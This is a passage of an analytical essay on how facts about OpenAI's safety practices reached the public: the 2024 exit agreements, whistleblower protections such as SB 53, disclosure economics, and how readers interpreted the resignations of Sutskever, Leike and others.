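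For others, the release was less clear than it sounded. Some emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and the METR employee wasn't sure what legal force an email had, because the contract required both parties to sign any change. Another person, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the requirement to keep that ban secret, so they didn't tell others they were free to speak until human resources gave permission. By the time *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly said that the company had released them.

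OpenAI also made no clear promise to let critics sell their equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had moved to a rival, but the spokesperson didn't address whether someone who had criticised the company in public could sell.

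### Did other companies use similar clauses?

Anthropic also used agreements that banned criticism of the company, though on milder terms. After LessWrong users raised the matter in summer 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included these bans in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce existing bans against people who raised safety concerns.

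McCandlish didn't deny that the company had used secret bans, but said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point. A former employee disputed this, saying theirs had been "very explicit that I could not discuss the existence or terms". Anthropic then released this person from the whole agreement.

Both companies' clauses were secret, so both could mislead outsiders about why former staff were quiet. But they put very different pressure on people. Companies generally offer severance to staff they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost a payment they had not yet earned. A startup founder in the same discussion said that both clauses appeared in standard templates he had received from a law firm and an investor. That makes it plausible that nobody at Anthropic had thought much about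 them, though a company founded by people who had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership might have been expected to notice. Anthropic announced its change of policy only after outsiders had asked, more than a month after the Vox articles.

Two signers of the letter *A Right to Warn* had worked at Google DeepMind, and the letter complained of "broad confidentiality agreements" across the industry. This is evidence that staff at more than one company felt restricted by confidentiality, but not that DeepMind banned criticism or threatened anyone's equity.

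### Confidentiality and fear of retaliation

The METR employee thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more than the exit agreements to keep researchers quiet. A confidentiality agreement already forbids staff to reveal what they saw at work. The exit agreements' ban on criticism therefore added a restriction only for people who wanted to criticise the company using public information.

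This distinction helps explain which facts came out late. Without the exit agreements, former staff could have said sooner and more openly that they distrusted OpenAI's leaders. They would still have risked a lawsuit by revealing that the India test had skipped its safety review or that the superalignment team had received too little computing power. OpenAI released most former staff in May 2024, but Sutskever's memos became public only in March 2025, and Amodei's notes only in April 2026. The exit agreements can't be the main cause of those delays, at least for anyone who had been released.

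People also feared retaliation that no contract mentioned. According to the METR employee, a company might respond to criticism by losing interest in working with the critic on research, enforcing confidentiality more strictly, making life harder for the critic's friends inside, or telling other staff that the critic had behaved badly. A researcher who depends on access to a company's models has reason to worry about all of these. Some researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

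Current staff also risked losing their jobs. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that several current OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn* anonymously because they feared retaliation. They had seen OpenAI fire Aschenbrenner that spring after he complained about security, and a colleague who doubted the company's explanation for firing him might have decided to say nothing.

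Equity gave insiders a reason to play down problems in public, even without a threat attached. Until they sell their equity, staff who damage OpenAI's reputation may reduce the value of their own savings, as Markov pointed out about himself.

### The limits of whistleblower law

US law has mostly protected whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing by their own organisation, when they report illegal acts. But many of the facts in the previous section probably involved no crime. A company can break a public promise about computing power or skip a voluntary safety review, or someone there can mislead a colleague about a lawyer's opinion, without clearly breaking the law in a way that would protect the person who reports it.

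*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that boards and other internal arrangements aren't enough to overcome them. Because governments were not yet supervising the companies effectively, staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be ignoring the problem, and whistleblower law did not cover risks that were not yet regulated.

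They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people had already earned.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
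4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Twelve days before the letter, OpenAI had promised to drop its ban on criticism. The letter's first principle would have gone further by also barring the company from shutting critics out of tender offers, since that interferes with their vested equity.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an anonymous internal process, once an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing more confidential information than necessary. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company that makes this decision can block the disclosures the principle is meant to protect, but leaving it to each employee means the company could lose secrets because of one person's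 bad judgement. An independent body could settle these disputes, but none had this role when the signatories wrote.

OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate", and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline met part of the second principle, but the committee could not serve as the independent organisation it called for, because OpenAI board members and safety leaders ran the committee.

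Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person then working at an AI company who signed the letter by name. All four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously. This somewhat supports the claim that staff were afraid, but it can't show how many of their colleagues agreed with the signatories.

### How the facts came out

Outsiders learned fastest from resignation statements. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* quotes Leike's, in which he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but gave no figures. Someone who wants to keep to a confidentiality agreement can describe a dispute in general terms, so outsiders learn that something is wrong but not how serious it is.

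Reporters could then look for the details. On the day of Leike's statement, TechCrunch quoted someone from the team on the refused requests for computing power, and four days later Fortune reported on the 20% pledge. The superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, so dozens of people probably knew at least part of the story. They had less reason to stay quiet once the team and its leaders were gone.

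Journalism worked best when reporters obtained documents. After Piper's first article, Altman could still present the threat to equity as an oversight that he was already fixing. Her second article showed readers the signatures. A company can more easily deny claims based only on interviews. Microsoft, for example, first disputed Kokotajlo's account of the India test and later confirmed it. Reporters also choose which stories are worth months of work, so they favour conflicts between famous people over, say, a badly designed safety test.

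Lawsuits can force information out through discovery, in which each side of an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Murati's testimony in Musk's case put some of her complaints about Altman on record. Former staff can also volunteer information, as Markov did in his declaration. He was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who in April 2025 asked the judge to hear their views. People have more to lose by lying in court than in an interview, but a court hears only evidence relevant to the dispute. Musk's case was about OpenAI's structure, so evidence about its safety work came up only where it helped one of the sides.

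Some later publications mainly collected what was already available. Fortune reported that "The OpenAI Files", which two watchdog groups published in June 2025, drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. A collection like this can be very useful to someone who missed the original stories, but a reader who had seen them all would learn less from it than its length suggests.

The remaining route is for companies to report incidents themselves. They usually have the best technical information and can publish it quickly, but they choose what to leave out unless somebody else has access to the same evidence.

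### Protections added since 2024

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly closes the legal gap that the *Right to Warn* signatories described. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the danger doesn't come from breaking a law. It also protects reports that a company has violated the act. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

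The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It would not protect someone who told a newspaper about a broken promise on computing power. The act also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public could learn of an incident much later than the government.

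Companies have also set up or described internal procedures. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the row over exit agreements. When campaigners called on AI companies to publish their policies in 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six they examined that already had. A published policy lets people compare their rights before they accept a job, though managers may not follow even a good one. Some staff told the campaigners that they didn't know how their company's process worked and felt uncomfortable asking.

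Anthropic's procedure shows why it matters who receives staff complaints. In 2024 an employee explained online that staff could use an outside platform to anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Reports went to the executive responsible for the policy. Staff who didn't trust that executive could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, was in charge of such reports. After another user pointed out the family connection, the employee agreed that it might be uncomfortable to complain to her about her brother and said he would suggest adding another board member as an option.

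Internal procedures can also add to the delay. In the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise their concerns at work. The public may not need to hear about a problem that managers fix, but if they ignore it, the employee may have lost months and the company may have a good idea of who is likely to complain next.

### Were companies faster in 2026?

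Some incidents in 2026 became public much sooner than the events of 2023 and 2024. In September, OpenAI disclosed an incident from about three months earlier, in June, involving one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google confirmed the same month that an incident had occurred during a test in May, about four months earlier. By comparison, the hack of OpenAI's internal forum took about 15 months to reach the newspapers, and the missing safety review in India took about 18.

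These are different kinds of fact, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether companies have become more open. An AI agent that reaches another organisation's website may leave records there, and the company that runs the agent knows others could find them. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have found the missing safety review that way. A broken promise about computing power or a misleading statement to a colleague is even harder to detect from outside, and a company has more reason to keep it quiet because such conduct reflects on its leaders as well as its technology.

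Of the earlier cases, the forum hack is the most similar to the Medicare incident, because both were security incidents with a definite date. OpenAI decided in 2023 that it did not need to tell the public about the hack, but in 2026 it disclosed the Medicare incident within months. This may reflect a change in policy, or it may be because only the Medicare incident involved another organisation.

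Recent lags are also hard to measure, because the comparison can't include facts that are still secret. In autumn 2026, the only measurable lags for events of that summer were short ones. If staff discovered a broken promise in June 2026 and it takes two and a half years to come out, as more of Sutskever's memos did, it won't appear in the comparison until the end of 2028.

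## What could outsiders infer from resignations and silence?

Until May 2024, outsiders had little evidence about OpenAI's safety work except who was leaving and what they said when they left. Most of them said nothing critical. How reassuring that silence was depended on what they stood to lose by speaking, since people who had seen something alarming would presumably mention it if they could do so freely.

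### When silence is informative

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can conceal any of them, but he can't lie, because the buyer can check what he says. A buyer who understands his motives assumes that anything he leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached essentially the same result.

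CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument as a single step that repeats. Suppose products range in quality from 1 to 5, and buyers at first assume that every silent seller's product is average. The seller with a 5 discloses its quality so that buyers don't mistake it for a 3. The silent sellers' products now range from 1 to 4 and average 2.5, so the seller with a 4 gains by disclosing too. The sellers with a 3 and then a 2 follow, until buyers can take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

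Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure: buyers must know that the seller always has the information, and disclosure must cost nothing. If speaking is costly, sellers whose news isn't good enough to justify the cost keep quiet, and if buyers can't tell whether a seller knows anything, silence may only mean ignorance (*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, 2026). But a small cost need not prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that it remains possible unless speaking would leave some people worse off than if everyone assumed the worst about them.

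Outsiders take a departing employee's silence as good news because they expect unhappy leavers to complain, whereas they take a seller's silence as bad news because they expect sellers to boast. *No news is good news*, a model of how companies disclose information when they might face lawsuits, includes both cases. It also shows that silence is weak evidence of good news, because anyone can stay silent. Outsiders therefore can't tell a contented former employee from one who is afraid to speak.

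The people who left OpenAI met neither condition well. Speaking out could cost them years of pay, and many of them didn't know the facts in question. A researcher who had never heard about the test in India couldn't have disclosed it, whatever their contract allowed.

### Three silent leavers

Suppose three researchers leave a company's safety team and none of them criticises it. An outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they share serious concerns about the company. If they have no such concerns, they will certainly stay silent. If they do have concerns and are free to speak, each has a 30% chance of staying silent, perhaps because they dislike publicity.

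If the three decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent despite their concerns is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Multiplying the even starting odds by 0.027 lowers the probability of serious concerns to about 3%. But if the company has banned criticism and a concerned leaver stays silent 95% of the time, there is an 86% chance that all three stay silent even if there are serious concerns. Their silence then lowers the probability of serious concerns only from 50% to 46%.

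The table adds two intermediate cases. All the numbers are invented.

| What the outsider assumes | Chance of three silences if there are serious concerns | Probability of serious concerns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The leavers are free to speak and decide independently | 3% | 3% |
| They are free to speak but all do the same thing | 30% | 23% |
| There is an even chance that a ban exists | 44% | 31% |
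| A ban exists | 86% | 46% |

An outsider who doesn't know about the ban is wrongly reassured, and more so with each silent departure. After ten, they would be almost certain that nothing was wrong, while someone who knew about the ban would still see a 37% chance that something was. An outsider who only suspects a ban avoids much of this error.

Vox's report on the exit agreements therefore changed what outsiders could infer from every earlier silence. On learning of the ban, the outsider in the example should raise their estimate from 3% to 46%, even though no former employee has yet criticized the company. This only corrects the earlier mistake and leaves the outsider slightly below where they started. To go above 50%, they would need further evidence, such as the company's decision to use the contract at all.

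The result also depends on whether the three leavers decide independently to stay silent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when people lose something by disclosing a verifiable fact, they may reveal less if they expect someone else to reveal it. Each leaver might be waiting for the other two to speak. Outsiders could then infer less from their silence than from three independent decisions, which is why the table's second row gives 23% instead of 3%.

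OpenAI's release of most former staff made later silences somewhat more informative. If confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation still kept a concerned departing employee quiet 70% of the time, three silences would lower the probability from 50% to 26%.

### Do such agreements make employers look better?

There is evidence from other workplaces that non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from speaking out. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct. They compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, changed in these states and in states that kept their old laws.

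According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the later, published version, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Workers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs but no more on the advantages. In their earlier version, Sockin and colleagues argued that workers were having no more bad experiences than before but were reporting more of them. Ratings fell mainly at employers whose ratings were already low, so the agreements had been making bad employers look more like good ones.

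These percentages can't be applied directly to OpenAI. The laws concerned illegal conduct, and Glassdoor reviewers could post anonymously. A well-known researcher with equity at stake had more to lose by speaking, so OpenAI's agreement may have suppressed a larger share of the criticism.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found a similar effect in the business press. After states weakened agreements that covered misconduct, the press published more articles about the affected companies, the articles were more negative, and markets reacted to them more strongly. This suggests that investors had not already assumed the worst about companies whose staff were quiet.

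### OpenAI's own silence

OpenAI resembled Milgrom's salesman more closely than its former staff did. It knew how much computing power the superalignment team had received, everyone knew it had this information, and no exit agreement prevented it from disclosing the amount. Yet Altman and Brockman gave no figure when they replied to Leike's complaints on 18 May 2024, although a company that had kept its promise would have had an excellent reason to publish one.

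Three days before Fortune reported the broken promise, a sceptical reader could have concluded from this reply that the figure was poor. The inference was reasonable but not certain, because a company may also hide such figures from competitors. A short silence can also mean the company hasn't decided what to do. On 18 May, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* noted that OpenAI had not commented on freeing former staff from the ban on criticism. OpenAI began freeing them five days later.

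People often fail to draw this kind of inference. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) gave one player a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The player could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate, so by Milgrom's logic the guesser should have treated silence as a 1. When the first player said nothing, the guesses were too high on average. Some players with middling numbers correctly expected this and kept quiet. Guessers improved with immediate feedback after every round, but learned much more slowly without it.

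People who follow AI companies rarely get quick feedback. Those who wondered about the superalignment team's share of computing power waited almost two years for even a disputed estimate.

The same failing would have done little harm when outsiders judged former staff. Someone who draws no conclusion from three silent departures stays at 50%, close to the 46% they would reach by accounting for the ban. The outsiders most at risk of false reassurance were those who thought carefully about the silence but didn't know OpenAI was paying for it.

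### What Kokotajlo's sacrifice showed

When Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, he expected to lose at least 85% of his family's net worth. Economists call an act like this a costly signal. Milgrom cites Michael Spence's 1973 proposal that talented workers get more education to show employers how able they are. Such a signal is convincing only if people who lack the quality it is meant to show would not find it worth sending.

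Kokotajlo's refusal kept him free to criticise OpenAI. Someone with no criticism to make would have little use for that freedom, so his choice is strong evidence that he was sincere. He might also have objected to secret contracts on principle, whatever he thought of the company's safety work. But he had said he resigned because he had lost confidence in the company, and he is unlikely to have given up so much if that was a pretence.

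After Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, one LessWrong reader asked whether Kokotajlo had lost his. The answer matters for judging the company, but it has little bearing on Kokotajlo's sincerity, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

The cost doesn't show that he was right. Suppose an outsider started at 60% that OpenAI would behave responsibly and is now certain that he was sincere. Suppose an employee in his position would lose confidence 40% of the time if the company were going to behave irresponsibly and 20% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, and the outsider's probability falls to 43%. It would fall no further if he had given up ten times as much money, because the outsider is already certain that he was sincere. A person with so much at stake has good reason to check their reasoning, but can still make a sincere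 mistake.

Some people give up more than others just by resigning. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Sutskever could raise money for any project he liked, so he gave up less by leaving than most researchers would. Another could hardly imagine a job Leike would prefer to leading superalignment, unless he had changed his mind about OpenAI as Kokotajlo had. If that guess was right, Leike's resignation was a stronger signal than Sutskever's.

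### How readers interpreted three farewells

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024 but did not announce it until May, when he posted a short account of his work to the Effective Altruism Forum under the username William_S. One reader asked why he had left and why he was posting now, and added that he was probably under a non-disclosure agreement. Another asked what had motivated the post, and he answered, "No comment." A further reply suggested that he was under an agreement that also barred him from mentioning it.

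That reader had correctly guessed an unusual feature of OpenAI's contracts from the words "No comment." An unconcerned employee who was free to talk could have said that he wanted a rest or had found another job. Someone under a restriction was much more likely to say "No comment", so the reply was good evidence that a restriction existed. It was weaker evidence of what Saunders thought of the company, but it was still some evidence, because a ban on criticism would have allowed him to say something nice. Saunders did criticise OpenAI publicly in June.

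Leike's first announcement was also just two words, "I resigned." James Miller, commenting at the time, argued that Leike must have known how readers would interpret the absence of the usual thanks. People who leave on good terms nearly always say something warm, so leaving it out is a way to express unhappiness without making a statement that a lawyer could object to. Lukas Gloor, commenting on LessWrong, likewise thought that Leike's departure without comment already reflected badly on OpenAI.

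Arthur Breitman made the best guess about Leike's reasons for resigning. He thought the company's culture and priorities had probably shifted, so safety teams weren't getting staff or computing chips. He had low confidence in this explanation, but high confidence that outsiders could hardly do better. Leike's longer statement on 17 May largely supported his guess.

Some people drew a more reassuring conclusion from the silence. John David Pressman found Leike's curt announcement worrying, but reasoned that Leike would have broken any agreement if he had known of an imminent catastrophe. This fits the theory that a ban silences people only when they think the harm to themselves from speaking outweighs the benefit. Someone who expected a disaster within weeks would probably speak anyway. Even the silence of people under a ban was therefore some evidence against an immediate emergency, but very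 little evidence about slower problems such as broken promises or a weak safety panel. Other readers wanted to guarantee legal fees for former staff who broke their agreements, so that speaking would cost them less. One objected that companies might then avoid hiring people who worried openly about AI.

Sutskever's farewell was the hardest to interpret. He called it "an honor and a privilege" to have worked with his colleagues, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Gloor noted that withholding criticism is different from offering praise that rules out a critical interpretation. He thought Sutskever had given in to pressure, had been too agreeable, or was not very worried and had left mainly for a new project. Gloor tended to take people at their word, and thought it would reflect badly on Sutskever if Sutskever didn't believe what he had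 written.

Sutskever's farewell expressed confidence in Altman's leadership by name, which is harder to take at face value given his earlier memos against Altman. Gloor couldn't have seen those memos, and Sutskever may have changed his mind in the months after he wrote them. But people who leave a company commonly offer warm words whatever they think, so readers should have given his little weight even in May 2024.

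### Other reasons for leaving

Sutskever announced a new project in his farewell, which explains part of his departure. But a researcher who had lost confidence in his employer would also need something else to do, so the project barely helps outsiders judge whether he had. A new project explains Leike's departure less well, because his first announcement didn't mention one and his second described a long disagreement.

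Internal politics better explains why Sutskever and Leike left. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, who was soon reinstated, and one LessWrong commenter thought it obvious that Sutskever was leaving because he didn't believe Altman should be in charge. Another said Leike left because he was an ally of Sutskever. Politics would also explain why the two men left so close together.

But a political explanation isn't necessarily reassuring. One commenter described OpenAI as a set of competing factions and said the one most concerned with safety had lost influence because of commercial pressure and the failed attempt to remove Altman. The commenter thought the company's safety work had been genuine, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying instead of obscure research. A second commenter replied that if the other faction held the real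 power, its values were in practice the company's values. They disagreed about OpenAI's past sincerity, but both accounts give outsiders reason to expect less safety work in future. Someone could avoid that conclusion by arguing that the losing faction had been wrong about what safety required.

Readers also looked for clues in the timing of the resignations, which came the day after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o. One reader suspected that the company had planned the launch to drown out coverage of the departures, another that the two men had chosen the moment to gain attention, and a third that Sutskever had waited to see the work finished. All three theories fit the date, so readers couldn't use it to choose between them.

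Ordinary turnover is the least alarming explanation. A commenter counted seven safety-focused people who had left since the board's vote, but the list included Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired for alleged leaks. Their dismissals may be evidence about the company, but they weren't resignations in protest. Two executives without an obvious connection to safety had also just left, so the departures weren't confined to worried researchers.

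One of OpenAI's safety papers had twelve authors. By mid-May, four of them had left (Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov), but only two had resigned. If 15% of staff leave in an ordinary year, or about 7.5% in six months, a rough calculation puts the chance of losing at least four of the twelve in six months at about 1%. The chance of losing at least two is about 23%. Even the 1% figure overstates how unusual the departures were, because readers picked out this group after noticing that its members had left.

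The departure of both leaders of the same team is harder to explain by chance. At the same rate, two particular people would both leave within six months only about 0.6% of the time if their decisions were unrelated. Their decisions were probably related, but that is equally consistent with two allies having lost a power struggle and with two researchers having separately lost confidence in the company.

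## Were the public revelations news to outsiders?

The revelations of May 2024 greatly lowered some outsiders' opinion of OpenAI and barely changed others'. A revelation was news to a group if its members changed their stated probabilities, or their stated judgements where they gave no numbers, when it was published. Financial economists use much the same test, called an event study, to measure how much of an announcement was new to investors.

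### How event studies work

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the usual steps. The researcher chooses a short event window around the announcement, often that day and the next. They then estimate the share's normal return, which is what it would have earned without the announcement, usually from how it has moved with the market in the past. Subtracting the normal return from the actual return gives the abnormal return, which measures the effect of the news.

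Only the unexpected part of an announcement should move a company's share price. In one example, MacKinlay compared 600 quarterly profit announcements by 30 large American companies with analysts' average forecasts. He counted an announcement as good or bad news only if profits differed from the forecast by more than 2.5%. He classed 173 of the 600 as no news, although each gave investors an official figure for the first time. He also suggests looking at returns before the announcement, because investors may have learned the news early.

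A price may also move very little because investors already thought the event likely. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, correct for this with a simple formula:

full effect = change in price ÷ (1 − probability of the event beforehand)

The formula works for beliefs too. The imaginary reader from the earlier example thought it 45% likely that OpenAI would miss a safety pledge, and their belief fell from 60% to 20% when they learned that it had. Dividing the 40-point drop by 0.55, the chance they had given to the pledge being kept, gives 73 points. This is the gap between 20% and the 93% they would have reached if OpenAI had kept the pledge.

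A second reader would draw the same conclusions but was already 90% sure that OpenAI had missed the pledge. This reader starts at about 27% and also falls to 20%. The drop is only 7.3 points, but dividing it by 0.1, the chance this reader gave to OpenAI having kept the pledge, gives 73 again. The broken pledge matters equally to both readers' opinions of OpenAI, but the second had already accounted for most of it.

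### Why the test works badly here

Snowberg and colleagues found that the results of event studies depend heavily on the window the researcher chooses, the probability they assume beforehand, and what else happens in the window. Their main example is the 2004 American presidential election. They used a prediction market contract that paid out if George W. Bush won, so its price gave his chance of winning at any moment. By comparing that price with share prices through election night, they estimated that American shares were worth 2.1% more under Bush than under John Kerry.

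They then tried to get the same answer without the prediction market. With Bush's chances set at 50%, nine reasonable event windows gave results from −1.5% to 2.6%. Including chances of 30% and 90% widened the range to −7.5% to 12.8%. Only one of the 27 combinations of window and probability gave 2.1%.

Researchers have even less data on reactions to the OpenAI revelations. OpenAI had no public share price, and hardly anyone had written down a probability that it would behave responsibly. In May 2024 people sometimes gave a number, but without an earlier one to compare it with. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote that he remained "optimistic", with about a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction that decade, but called the splits among AI companies' leaders "not a good sign". Because his figure was for extinction, it might have stayed the same even if he had lost trust in OpenAI.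 John David Pressman rated his concern at 5 or 6 out of 10, which can't be converted into a probability.

Several things also happened at once, so someone who said on 22 May that they trusted OpenAI less could have been reacting to any of them. Between the launch of GPT-4o and Vox's second article, outsiders heard about two resignations, Leike's complaints, the exit agreements, Altman's apology and the broken promise on computing power. In the same week, John Schulman, who was expected to take over Leike's work, gave a long interview about AGI. One LessWrong reader found it "terrifying" that he had so little to say about safety, while another replied that OpenAI's lack of a plan was "not news".

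A single extra event in the study window can reverse the result. Snowberg and colleagues show that a researcher using a simple study of the 2006 congressional elections might conclude that the Democrats' victory in the House cut share prices by over 2%. If the window also included the resignation of defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the researcher would conclude that the victory had raised prices by over 2%.

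Information about OpenAI had also been leaking for months. On LessWrong, the user Linch wondered whether OpenAI would keep its promise on computing power now that the team's leaders had gone, apparently unaware that it had already fallen short. Another user pointed out that press reports from November 2023 had hinted at the shortfall. Fortune's report of 21 May would have been news to Linch but mostly confirmation to the other user. In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman had never thought the promise was very large, because a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power might be quite little by 2027.

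Departures of safety researchers from OpenAI need to be compared with how many prominent staff would have left anyway. Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to list the ten most important people, past or present, in OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and more than 70% of those named had left. A reader then asked one of the chatbots for the leading people who worked on making OpenAI's systems more capable, and found that 60% of them had left too, a difference of about one name in ten. Chatbots' lists are crude evidence, but much of what looked like an exodus of safety researchers may have been high turnover among OpenAI's best-known staff.

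### Reactions in May 2024

Some outsiders had already lost confidence. One commenter on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* had been "tentatively optimistic" about the company for a time in 2023. By the time of the resignations, they already thought the safety researchers were powerless, so the news didn't worsen their estimate of the risk.

The reader who did lower their opinion of OpenAI asked how anyone could have been sure before the resignations. The first commenter listed OpenAI's enthusiasm for selling products, its choice of safety approach, the fight over the board, and Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. All of this was public before May 2024, so the commenter could well have reached their conclusion early, but they wrote the list only after the resignations. Kokotajlo's resignation in April had also played a part, but the commenter said it hadn't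 changed their mind much.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had long argued for regulating the industry, thanked Leike for "confirming what we already suspected/knew". Because he wrote both "suspected" and "knew", it is unclear whether Leike had told him anything new.

At the other extreme, one user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good, wrote that until the week before they had trusted OpenAI "to an unreasonable degree". They had expected the company to build AGI and share the proceeds with everyone out of pure altruism, but they no longer wanted Altman in charge of it. This is the clearest recorded case of a revelation changing an outsider's mind, though only one of the user's two reasons, the safety team's loss of faith, came from that week's news about OpenAI's staff. The other was the technology industry's lobbying against safety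 rules.

Mowshowitz came close to stating in advance what would change his view of OpenAI. He wrote that a week earlier he would have named Sutskever and Leike as the people, other than Altman and the board, whose departure would most damage his confidence in the company's handling of AGI. For him, the best staffing news would have been Sutskever returning to the office to run the superalignment team with all the resources he needed. Someone who would gain confidence from Sutskever's return should lose some when he leaves.

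How much confidence outsiders should lose after a resignation depends on how likely it already seemed. Sutskever had stayed away from the office since November, and "where is Ilya?" had become a running joke, so close followers could have absorbed much of the bad news about him before he resigned. Leike had given no comparable public sign that he was leaving, so they probably learned more from his resignation. Mowshowitz did not say how much his own confidence fell.

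The resignations also changed how some people understood earlier events. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, law professor Salib (2024) argued that they made it harder to see the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 as ordinary corporate politics. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI to work, so he thought such people would leave only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. He also thought closing the superalignment team was irresponsible even if OpenAI had honestly changed its mind about the danger, because the company had called its work a threat to human existence only ten months earlier.

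Salib was too quick to rule out politics. Sutskever had joined a failed attempt to remove his boss, so he might well have left whatever the dispute was about. Leike's complaints about resources are harder to explain as politics. A reader might start by giving even odds to a purely political dispute and a real one over safety. If Sutskever's departure is 80% likely in the first case and 90% in the second, it raises the probability of the safety explanation only from 50% to 53%. If Leike's complaints are three times as likely in the second case, they then raise it to 77%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Salib's conclusion should rest mainly on what Leike said.

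### Who already knew about the exit agreements?

The exit agreements surprised even some people who expected little of OpenAI. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter, who already had "a pretty dim view", was "a bit" surprised that people could lose equity they had earned. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked with OpenAI researchers in 2019 and 2020 on a report that stressed how important it was for staff to be able to raise concerns. He said the news left him "shaken" and hoped there was an explanation he didn't know about.

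Others knew or had guessed part of the story. The LessWrong user who posted about the resignations thought that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows OpenAI closely, had known about the agreements "for a while". The claim is second-hand and doesn't specify which terms Gwern knew about.

Before Vox published its report, one commenter had inferred from former employees' repeated silence that OpenAI used a secret agreement, and presumed that it was tied to equity. The report confirmed this guess and revealed that people could lose even vested equity by breaking the agreement. The commenter then realised that Sutskever might have had billions of dollars at stake when he wrote his farewell.

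One term of OpenAI's exit agreements was familiar to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He believed that agreements not to criticise a company often forbade people to mention the agreement itself, though he disliked the practice. But he called OpenAI's behaviour as a whole "absolutely outrageous" and far outside the industry norms he knew. A simple yes or no to whether the exit agreements were news to him would therefore be misleading.

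### Reactions outside the AI safety community

People who were not worried about advanced AI could accept every fact and still see no reason for alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Leike's sense of urgency showed a distorted view of reality, and sympathised with the colleagues who had sidelined Leike's team. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, wasn't worried about human extinction either, but Altman claimed to be worried, so Lee thought Altman should explain whether OpenAI had stopped believing in the danger or had just disliked the team's approach.

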